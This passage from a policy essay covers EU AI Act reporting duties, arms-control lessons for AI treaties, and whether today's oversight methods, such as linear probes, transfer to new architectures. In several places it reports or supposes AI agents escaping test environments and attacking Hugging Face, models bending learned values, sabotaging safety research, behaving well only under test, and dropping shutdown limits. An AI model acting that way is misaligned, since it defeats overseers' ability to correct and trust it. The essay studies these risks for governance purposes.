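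The AI Act shows how much can depend on general wording. It requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. The term "serious incident" applies to any architecture, but the AI Office and a company can reasonably disagree about whether one has occurred.

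The other dispute is about when the Act begins to apply. Some lawyers argue that it covers models on the market but not models still in testing, which would exclude the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who responds that the Act won't apply during testing but will if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading makes sense for systems that can cause harm before release. Courts may still reject it, and companies can't be sure which duties apply until they decide.

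A rule that names no technology can also depend on how systems work. The AI Act originally focused on uses, on the assumption that each system had a fairly definite purpose. The provisions added to fix this were less technology-neutral, but they probably made the law last longer by covering systems it would otherwise have missed. Leaving out technical terms helps only if the rule still covers the systems that matter.

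The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) suggests a useful compromise. It lists particular security measures but lets a company replace them with others that achieve the same objectives. A small developer can follow the list, and a developer with a better method doesn't have to wait for an amendment. The regulator needs enough expertise to tell whether the replacement is as good. The Code also requires each company to reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if a change in how it develops models could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. A company that changes its architecture two months after a reassessment may therefore have to do another one before the year is up.

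Transparency duties don't need much revision because they require a developer to explain its methods without prescribing them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. On their own, however, these duties don't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous system that it has described accurately.

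Some opponents of AI regulation object instead that a rule based on ability rather than method would keep growing in scope. By one rough estimate, the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million would cost $1,000 three years later, and far more people could afford it. A regulator that kept the same ability threshold would have to watch more companies and countries each year, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialised data centres. There is also no clear line between AI and other software, so a rule about powerful systems that help people do things might cover most programs. Limiting the rule to the strongest systems at any given time wouldn't entirely solve this, because if the rule held those systems back, more developers would catch up.

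The objection is right that the threshold would cover more systems over time. But if an ability stays equally dangerous as it gets cheaper, the number of dangerous systems really is growing, and a rule tied to an older method would cover fewer only because it missed some of them. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a government can supervise five companies closely but not 5,000. Reviews should therefore be able to raise the threshold when defences improve, for example after software companies have fixed the flaws that a certain level of ability can exploit. For abilities that remain dangerous when thousands of people have them, regulators would have to rely more on protecting the likely targets.

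### What OpenAI had to report about Astra

GPT-6 Astra was an early test of whether a reporting duty can catch a change of architecture. OpenAI has signed the Code, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a month before the model's release. A signatory has to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. Samwald and colleagues require the report to include:

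- a high-level description of the architecture, and how it differs from the developer's other models on the market;
- the reasons the developer considers the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- any material change in the risk landscape, such as a novel architecture that greatly improves efficiency or ability, or a chain of thought that people find less legible.

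The developer also has to keep a detailed description of the architecture ready in case the AI Office asks for it.

If Astra uses recurrent depth and OpenAI's earlier models didn't, the first item covers the change. The third is more open to argument. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, so OpenAI might argue that the design wasn't a material advance. A short chain of thought can also be legible while leaving out what a monitor needs. But the Code gives legibility only as an example of information about how well safeguards work, and OpenAI's tests found a substantial decrease in monitorability. The wording about effects therefore applies more clearly than the wording about architecture, and this would be true whatever had caused the decrease.

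A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one without delay. The interim report must include the reasons for accepting the risks and any material changes, but not the general description of the architecture. If Astra reached the EU market on 3 September, the full report was due no later than 24 September.

The 2025 position paper requested that developers evaluate and report monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the Code turns this request into a filing to the AI Office. The public first learned about the reported recurrent depth from the press, before the release. That doesn't mean OpenAI broke the rule, because the report wasn't due yet and goes to the regulator rather than the public. The Code requires a public summary only when needed to assess or reduce systemic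 risk, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether the report arrived or what it contained, so outsiders can't tell whether the requirement worked.

The Commission's known enforcement has focused on other matters. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission's first requests for information asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor them after release. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A reporting duty can't tell the Commission what a company's agents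 are doing if the company itself doesn't know, which Virkkunen said is sometimes the case.

The Commission is still in a stronger position than it was in the spring. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the company's Mythos model and still couldn't say whether it would get access. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

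The reporting duty would be more useful if it applied before the developer had chosen the architecture and paid for the training. Each Model Report must also describe in general terms how the developer's more advanced models may differ, but only in abilities and tendencies. Adding architecture and monitorability to that description could give the AI Office some warning before the next design is finished. The office could also publish each report's arrival date and confirm which required subjects the report covered. This would reveal no trade secrets, and outsiders could at least see whether a developer had met its duty to report a change like Astra's.

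## How fast-changing software differs from weapons

A government can order a company to report a new architecture, but international limits depend on agreements between governments. Countries have the most experience with such agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. How much of that experience applies to AI depends largely on what inspectors can see and how quickly it changes.

### How arms control works

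Countries in an arms control treaty first agree on what it limits, precisely enough that each would recognise the items on the other's territory, and then count or inspect them. Each country also needs to detect a violation while it can still respond, for instance by building more weapons of its own.

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. Its main limits allowed each side to deploy 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Under the text of the *New START Treaty*, a long-range missile starts to count when it first leaves the factory, and a silo starts to count when builders first install and close its door. If a missile travels in a launch canister, the canister counts as containing a missile from the time it leaves the plant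 where workers loaded it, so inspectors don't need to open it.

Some of New START's counting rules gave up accuracy to make checking easier. Each bomber counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each missile had a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, which helped American satellites follow it. Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year. During the ten at military bases, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to protect secrets.

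Suppose a country secretly puts two extra warheads on each of 40 of its 400 missiles. An inspection of one randomly chosen missile has a 10 percent chance of finding the violation, so the chance of finding it within n inspections is 1 − 0.9^n, or 65 percent after ten inspections and 88 percent after twenty. The 80 extra warheads put the country about 5 percent over its limit of 1,550. The other side can tolerate finding out a year or two late, because the advantage is small and takes time to enlarge.

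### What a missile has that a model lacks

| Feature | Long-range missile | Trained AI model | AI chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Fills a silo or a large vehicle | A file that fits on a hard drive | Large buildings with heavy power use |
| Making another | Needs a specialised factory | Takes minutes | Needs advanced chip factories |
| Changing it after an inspection | Slow, often visible | Quick and invisible | Slow for the hardware, quick for what runs on it |
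| Useful life | Decades | Often months at the frontier | Several years |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Someone could copy it over a ten-gigabit connection in under half an hour, and inspectors would still find the original where they expected it. Inspectors who count models would therefore learn little about how many copies a country can run.

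Inspectors also can't judge a system's abilities from the outside. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that a "smart" weapon may look the same as a "dumb" one, and that a country could update the software after inspectors leave. Cold War negotiators similarly found it hard to verify whether a given missile carried a nuclear warhead, so several treaties limited whole classes of missiles, whatever they carried. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that countries worried about swarms of small, intelligent drones could likewise ban all small armed drones. Such a ban works for AI in a distinctive vehicle, but not for a model that helps plan cyberattacks from a data centre.

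CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes inspecting weapons for AI chips and recording a cryptographic hash of their software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code. Inspectors could check months later that a drone still ran the approved program. But the hash wouldn't reveal a second copy of a model elsewhere, and a system that keeps learning would have a new hash after every update.

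### Comparing the rates of change

New START's predecessor also ran for 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The median time a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's capability index is about seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would change about 110 times during a 15-year treaty.

Some of those changes would be small, so the growth in ability matters more than the number of new leaders. New START gave both sides seven years to meet its limits. At METR's slower estimate of one doubling every seven months, AI time horizons would double 12 times in that period, rising about 4,000-fold. The trend may not last that long, but even if the doubling time lengthened to two years, time horizons would grow elevenfold before the limits applied.

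Military planners work with much longer periods. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, gives the example of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. Such plans assume that officials can estimate what science will make possible during a weapon's life. Generous and colleagues describe this as keeping two clocks in step, one for weapons development and one for science, and expect AI to put them out of step.

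Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the technology would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130 by 2040. Sensing technology would then be about 50 years ahead of what planners expected at the end of the last Columbia-class submarine's life, before that submarine had made its first deployment.

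The tenfold rate is an assumption, not a forecast, and AI may not be able to shorten sensor testing at sea by much. The two papers also share an author, Jason Pruet, so they don't independently support each other. But if they are even partly right, arms control relies on weapons technology changing slowly, and that slow pace could end.

### New weapons under old treaties

Past treaties have failed to anticipate new weapons. European powers banned poison gas before the First World War, but only when it was released from projectiles. Germany then released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable. The ban depended on the delivery method, so it had the same weakness as an AI rule that depends on the training method.

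New START's drafters expected new technology. They allowed both sides to modernise their forces, and under Article V either side could go to a joint commission if it saw "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" emerging. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the commission made decisions by consensus. The two governments could therefore discuss a new weapon, but neither had to accept limits on it.

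In March 2018, President Putin unveiled four weapons that the Carnegie Endowment (2019) calls "exotic". One of them, the hypersonic glide vehicle Avangard, launches on a kind of ballistic missile that New START already counted, then separates and glides towards its target. Russia showed Avangard in November 2019 "to maintain viability" of the treaty, according to a headline on the site Russian strategic nuclear forces. By contrast, PRIO's *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial* describes Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, an underwater drone, as strategic weapons outside the treaty. The Atlantic Council (2026) argues that Russia's new systems outside the treaty got around its limits and undermined its purpose without violating it.

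The weapons' slow development limited the damage. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment thought Burevestnik and Poseidon were unlikely to enter service before New START ended, even if the two countries extended it. PRIO still called them experimental after their tests in late 2025, more than seven years after Putin's speech. American negotiators had those years to propose changes, though they didn't secure any. On Epoch's index, the top model would change more than 50 times in seven years, so an AI treaty's version of Article V would need a much faster procedure and a way to settle disagreements.

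New START also had problems unrelated to technology. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so they covered only about nine of the treaty's 15 years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and Wasil and colleagues report that Putin cited Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* reports that they set no timetable.

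### Banning a purpose and listing items

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with new technology differently. It covers any toxic chemical unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Its schedules list chemicals that need particular attention. Members declare their work with these chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations.

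In 2019, after 22 years, the members extended the lists for the first time. They added the Novichok group of nerve agents after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The change brought these agents under the rules on declaration and inspection. The ban itself needed no revision, because it is based on purpose and already covered the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including those that nobody has yet invented.

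A purpose-based ban is hard to verify because inspectors can measure a chemical but not what somebody intends to do with it. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but Germany also used it as a weapon at Ypres. An inspector who finds ten tonnes of it has to work out how much the local waterworks needs, whether anyone has equipment for filling munitions, and whether the records make sense. The lists help inspectors decide where to start. If a member suspects another of cheating, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which Wasil and colleagues say can begin within 12 hours of notification and which the accused country can't refuse. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons and didn't comply with OPCW inspections.

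Countries have also banned lasers designed to blind people. Lamberth and Scharre note that the ban is based on a laser's intended use rather than its power or other technical features, and that it has worked so far. But they conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of limited military value. The ban may have lasted because armies don't need blinding lasers, in which case similar wording would do less to restrain the use of a technology as valuable as AI.

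The Biological Weapons Convention is as broad as the Chemical Weapons Convention but has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the treaty, and Wasil and colleagues report that the world learned of this from defectors. Inspection is difficult partly because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. Wan, Tefera and colleagues report in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that major powers blocked a verification proposal in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected one verification method over concerns about companies' proprietary information.

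Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They did the analysis at a two-day research event, so their categories may need more checking, but the share is too large for the Biological Weapons Convention to be a rare exception in lacking verification.

An AI treaty could copy the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries might ban the use of AI to attack nuclear command systems, whatever the technique, and separately keep a list of things to declare, such as large training runs and certain test results. A technical body could revise the list every few months without changing the ban.

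But AI has no equivalent of the chemical convention's quantity test. A country with hundreds of tonnes of a nerve agent can't plausibly claim to need it for medical research, whereas a single copy of a model can find software flaws for a defender to fix or an attacker to exploit. A purpose-based ban also assumes that somebody has the forbidden purpose. If a misaligned model escapes from its developer, nobody intended it. To cover that risk, the treaty would have to ban a result, such as operating a system that its developer can't reliably halt.

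In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. This rule covers how AI is used, so it doesn't depend on architecture. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. The rule would also be hard to verify in nuclear command and control, where it may matter most. Lamberth and Scharre think a rival probably couldn't observe what role AI plays there.

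### The dispute over counting AI

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about verification. The strongest system in each of three areas (non-proliferation, US–Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans) had no known major failures, although some violations may have stayed secret. Earlier systems did fail. When International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors concentrated on the facilities that governments declared, Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons. Governments then greatly strengthened the inspections.

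Baker proposes verifying large training runs rather than counting models. Mechanisms built into advanced chips would make this possible, and inspectors would check that they are present and intact. Baker thinks the main difficulties (secrecy, cost and a lack of legal precedent) could become no worse than those governments managed with nuclear weapons, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would first have to develop secure ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would also need to start with a limited verification system that they could expand, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

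Wasil and colleagues draw similar lessons from five international agreements. They consider inspection powers essential, expect governments to accept more transparency as the perceived danger grows, and recommend that any AI body have strong technical expertise so that it can adapt.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison. Their article calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a set of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, with nothing in the inventory changing. (A note at the end says that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas generated in a conversation with one of the authors, and that the authors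 edited it.)

The objection is convincing about models but weaker against Baker, who wants to check chips. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time can't be inspected or capped either, but they propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access. To enforce that, governments would need to know where chips go and who uses them, which is also much of what treaty inspectors would need to know. The article gives evidence that governments often don't know. Singapore charged three men with allegedly misrepresenting where servers were going, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. This lack of information is a problem for export controls as well as for a treaty.

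Dodge and Hochberg's political argument doesn't depend on counting. They expect China to break a treaty that American law would force US companies to obey, and to support one only if it helps China catch up. Baker deliberately leaves aside whether countries would want an agreement and asks only whether they could verify it. So even if Baker is right about the inspections, Dodge and Hochberg could still be right that no useful treaty will follow.

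### Verifying chips and data centres

Chips and data centres change more slowly than models and are much easier to find. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and let monitors observe it. Training could continue, but neither country could secretly prepare a very large run without breaking the agreement. Lamberth and Scharre add that controls on chips can work even if a few chips evade them, because a violator needs a large number of chips.

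Monitoring would have to be more frequent than under New START, which allowed eighteen inspections a year, or about one every three weeks. A ten-week training run could finish after three or four inspections, perhaps all at other sites. Daley warns that a system which detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Chips would therefore need to report continuously, ideally proving how much computation they had done without revealing the work itself. Daley regards the idea that this could protect a company's secrets from a foreign government as conjecture.

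Better monitoring can also make agreement harder. Records of chip use, combined with satellite images and hiring data, may reveal when a laboratory plans its next model or how quickly a country could expand its computing power. A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves the other side less certain and gives opponents of the treaty a reason to demand more access. Technical evidence can't determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

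Algorithmic progress is a more lasting problem, because it weakens the link between chips and ability. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If the same rate applied to a model that now takes 5,300 chips ten weeks to train, then three years later about 330 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. Inspectors could still look for physical chips, but the chips would fit in an ordinary server room instead of a large data centre.

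Baker recommends updating the threshold as efficiency improves. Under a treaty, this would probably bring in more countries as well as more companies. Baker's rough estimate that inspections would cost no more than those for nuclear non-proliferation applies to compute-intensive work in data centres, and it assumes that ordinary chips can't be used to get around the rules. That assumption would be much harder to defend if the same model needed only a sixteenth of the compute.

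The threshold also misses gains from letting a model reason longer after it has been trained. Running a copied model takes much less hardware than training one. Lamberth and Scharre note that open equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months of the originals, respectively. Chip inspections might delay the first model with a dangerous ability, or at least give warning of it, but they would do much less to stop the ability from spreading.

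Hardware verification therefore seems more useful for monitoring the largest training runs than for keeping a particular ability out of reach, as long as those runs keep producing the most capable models. Even monitoring them would take preparation. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later used in the nuclear test ban. A similar effort for AI would need short cycles of testing and revision, which the two countries could begin separately or unofficially before agreeing on a treaty.

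VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in November that the United States and China had a less ambitious plan, which was to work out how to share methods for testing advanced AI and warn each other of safety problems. In September they had discussed an emergency mechanism for serious incidents, but it wasn't yet operating. Such a mechanism wouldn't depend on counting models or setting a compute threshold, so more efficient training wouldn't undermine it. But a government can only pass on a warning if it knows about the incident, and the European Commission has found that developers don't always know what their own agents are doing.

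## What carries over from present systems to later ones

Treaty inspectors, regulators and developers can practise only on the AI systems that exist today. If later systems work very differently, much of that practice could be wasted. How much of it will still apply depends partly on how smoothly AI changes and partly on what people hope to reuse.

### The case for working on present systems

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind concentrates on current methods. The paper focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because nobody knows when such systems will arrive, DeepMind wants safety measures that a developer could put in place at any time. Its plan relies on five assumptions, two of which directly concern whether today's work will last.

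One assumption is that the current paradigm will continue. DeepMind defines the paradigm as more computation and data, learning and search methods that turn them into ability, and new algorithms that make this more efficient. It argues that companies have already invested heavily in hardware and skills for this approach, that they have little reason to fund alternatives while it keeps working, and that no mature alternative comes close. It also gives the counterargument that companies will have more reason to look for a cheaper approach if training keeps getting more expensive.

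This definition is broad. DeepMind's examples of a rival paradigm are computer emulations of human minds and systems that barely learn from data. A developer could replace the transformer, add recurrent depth or let models keep learning after release, and still be working within the current paradigm. DeepMind's assumption could therefore be correct even if the chain of thought stops being useful to overseers.

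The other assumption is approximate continuity, which means that general abilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, but not necessarily over time. If AI systems take over much of the research, effort could rise so fast that abilities increase sharply within months, and this would still fit the assumption. DeepMind answers that AI would then have to do most of the safety work too.

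DeepMind's approach can tolerate some surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general. A sudden gain in one narrow skill is less worrying because a model still can't carry out a real attack if it lacks the other skills required. The paper cites research in which forecasts of broad benchmark scores for models with ten times the compute were wrong by up to 20 percentage points. Scores on single tasks jump more often, but DeepMind found only a few cases where a score went from chance to above 90 percent. In each of the two cases it describes, training compute increased roughly tenfold or more.

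Some sudden jumps in capability come from how a task is scored. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if a model gets 20 tokens in a row right. A model that is right 80 percent of the time on each token will succeed on about 1 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per token it succeeds on 36 percent, and at 99 percent on 82 percent. An overseer who measured accuracy per token would have seen the improvement coming. But a cyberattack may also need every step to work, so the danger can jump even when the underlying skill grows steadily.

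If continuity holds, developers can try a safety method on each generation of models and correct it before the next. They can also use each generation to help make the next one safe, which DeepMind calls bootstrapping. Bootstrapping requires the earlier model to be aligned. Controls that stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm don't make it try its best at safety research, and sabotage of new research may be hard to detect.

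Another argument for present work, which doesn't depend on smooth trends, is that findings about neural networks have often remained true while the networks changed a great deal. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. They have kept finding them in new kinds of network, and the main partial remedy is still to train on such examples. Similarly, in biology, the "phage group" studied viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought them too simple to teach much about larger organisms. The group's work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which became a foundation of genetic engineering.

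The comparison with biology has a weakness, because all life shares an ancestry and the phage group already knew a lot about the organisms it hoped to explain. An alien who had studied only bacteria might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two. Researchers who want to understand much more advanced AI are partly in the alien's position, though they will see the intermediate generations of AI if progress is gradual enough.

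### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that methods which work on weaker systems will fail when abilities leap forward, an event he calls a "sharp left turn". The argument has four steps:

- At some point an AI system will generalise so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering without needing explicit training for its most skilled feats.
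- Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so capable systems tend towards similar abilities.
- Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers want.
- Limits that held during training, such as accepting shutdown, will therefore give way once the system can see that they obstruct its goals.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and gave them a taste for food and sex. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares also imagines a company that trains its systems to obey instructions and accept shutdown in many simulated environments, and decides that alignment was easy. Its test results are genuine, but they come from systems that haven't yet gone through what Soares calls the sharp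 left turn.

Critics reply that natural selection wasn't a very intelligent process, and that humans may have pulled ahead of other animals because they invented culture, which AI systems already learn from. Soares concedes that developers, unlike evolution, can foresee problems and adjust training. This concession seems important because evolution involved no test of whether people wanted to maximise their descendants, and no plan to correct them if they didn't. The analogy shows that training can produce goals other than the intended one, but it is weaker evidence that repeated testing can't reveal those goals.

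Recent experience supports a milder version of the argument. Pachocki writes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face respected a limit against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. He adds that a model with generally aligned thoughts can learn to bend them when further training rewards it for achieving very hard objectives. Alignment training had carried over only partly to the new situation. But people noticed the failure and could study it, as the continuity argument predicts.

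Steven Byrnes reviews the debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, including the opposite claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and ends up mostly pessimistic. In the comments, one reader argues that abilities should grow smoothly enough for developers to learn from each generation, unless AI starts improving itself. The response is that the absence of a sharp turn so far doesn't show that one will never come.

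More evidence may not settle this soon. Soares would reconsider if researchers gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain levels of ability without a turn, but he doesn't specify the levels in advance, so a good result on the next model would fit both views. He also admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

### Failure without a leap

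Present methods could also fail if progress is gradual. Developers can safely test an AI system only while it is unable to take control from them, but their safeguards have to work once it can. A system that can tell these situations apart might behave well only in the first. Other conditions may change around the same time, for example if AI systems start writing their successors.

The harm from losing a safeguard in the move to later systems depends on whether the developer needs all of its safeguards or only one. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of still working on later systems, and they fail independently. If the developer needs all three, the chance of success is about 30 percent. If any one is enough, it is about 96 percent. But a model that actively tries to defeat the safeguards could make them fail together, and then 96 percent would be far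 too high. Present research is therefore especially valuable if it can establish, while mistakes are still recoverable, whether models are working against their overseers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent pessimist, has argued that feedback loops and unexpected insights could produce the equivalent of a sudden jump in AI abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that feedback loops could drastically speed up progress, but still expects abilities to keep pace with the effort and computation behind them. Even then, a regulator whose staff and budget grow at the usual rate could fall behind.

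### If general AI has a different design

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun and Byrnes, expect general AI to come from a different design than today's language models. DeepMind's safety plan assumes that the current paradigm will continue. If progress stalls instead, the plan's failure would be relatively mild, because the risks would stop growing too. If another paradigm replaces the current one, DeepMind says it would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

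Current oversight methods would lose most of their value only if a new design replaced the present one and also lacked the properties those methods rely on. Researchers can already partly test whether other designs have these properties, because there are working language models that aren't transformers, and some white-box methods have been tried on them.

### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe that checks whether a model internally represents a statement as true, researchers take five steps:

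1. They collect examples with known labels, such as statements they know to be true or false.
2. They run the model on each example and record the numbers at one layer. These numbers form a vector, h.
3. They find a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score w · h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They test the probe on new examples, preferably of a different or harder kind.
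5. They choose the score at which the probe should raise an alarm.

Suppose a toy model has only two internal numbers, h = (2, 1), and let w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. The score is w · h + b = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), converts this to a 73 percent probability that the statement is true. Real models have thousands of numbers per layer, but the calculation is the same and takes very little compute.

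Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy as AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Moving white-box methods to other architectures

A recurrent model carries forward a state of fixed size and updates it with each new token, rather than using attention to look back at earlier tokens, so long texts take less computation to process. RWKV and Mamba are two well-known examples. Mamba is a state-space model that learns what to keep in its state and what to discard.

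In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several interpretability tools developed for transformers on recurrent neural networks. For the probe experiment, they used a version of Mamba and a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset. They further trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could recover the correct answer from the model's internal activations on hard Bob questions, where the model had learned to give a wrong one.

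The probes worked about as well on Mamba as on the transformer. One common type had an average AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. On both models, scores varied widely between tasks. The probes scored 0.97 and 0.96 on judging the sentiment of a text, but did no better than guessing on squaring numbers.

Anomaly detection was less consistent. The researchers combined the probe scores from every layer and measured how far each new case lay from the normal Alice cases. The average fell only from 0.84 on the transformer to 0.79 on Mamba. An overseer who relied on this average would have missed a much larger drop on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the detector was perfect on the transformer but scored 0.60 on Mamba.

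Paulo and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal states to change its behaviour. The effects were often weaker in the recurrent models, though in RWKV they were also more stable. A third tool, the tuned lens, translates the states at each layer into a prediction of the next token. It worked, but the researchers had to train a new lens for each model. Someone used to transformers could easily misread the lens's output in Mamba's early layers, where it showed the tokens the model had just read instead of a prediction. This happened because Mamba uses the same table of numbers to read and write tokens.

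Tools that depend on attention need more work to carry over. A transformer's attention scores show researchers directly how it weighs earlier tokens, but Mamba has no such scores. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites Mamba's calculations so that researchers can trace how individual tokens affect each other, then adapts attention-based methods to the result.

| Method | Result on recurrent models | Work needed |
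|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Similar average accuracy | Train new probes |
| Anomaly detection | Slightly worse on average, much worse on one task | Fit a new baseline |
| Steering | Often weaker, sometimes more stable | Calculate new vectors |
| Tuned lens | Worked, but early layers can mislead | Train a new lens for each model |
| Attention-based tools | Nothing to read directly | Reformulate the model's calculations |

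The probes, steering and lens all read or alter a running total of information that each layer adds to. Transformers and these recurrent models both have one, which probably explains much of the methods' success. A design without such a running total would be a harder test. Paulo and colleagues also didn't try methods that trace circuits, the chains of components that carry out a particular calculation.

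Later work suggests that the differences lie in circuits. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text, Mamba and the transformer Pythia had nearly identical arrangements for 99.98 percent of the representations in their middle layers. But *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared circuits in Mamba and a transformer and found an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of only 0.23.

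The two results measure different things, so both could be right. Models may represent the same concepts but use them differently. A probe only requires that a model represent the concept, but explaining how the model reaches a decision also requires knowing how it uses that concept. Wikipedia text also gives a model little occasion to plan or deceive, so finding similar features there doesn't guarantee similar features for planning and deception, where overseers most need them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether these methods reflect general properties of neural networks or only of transformers. Researchers don't yet know, for example, how recurrent models store information in their states, or how to trace causes through a series of updates.

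### Drift during training

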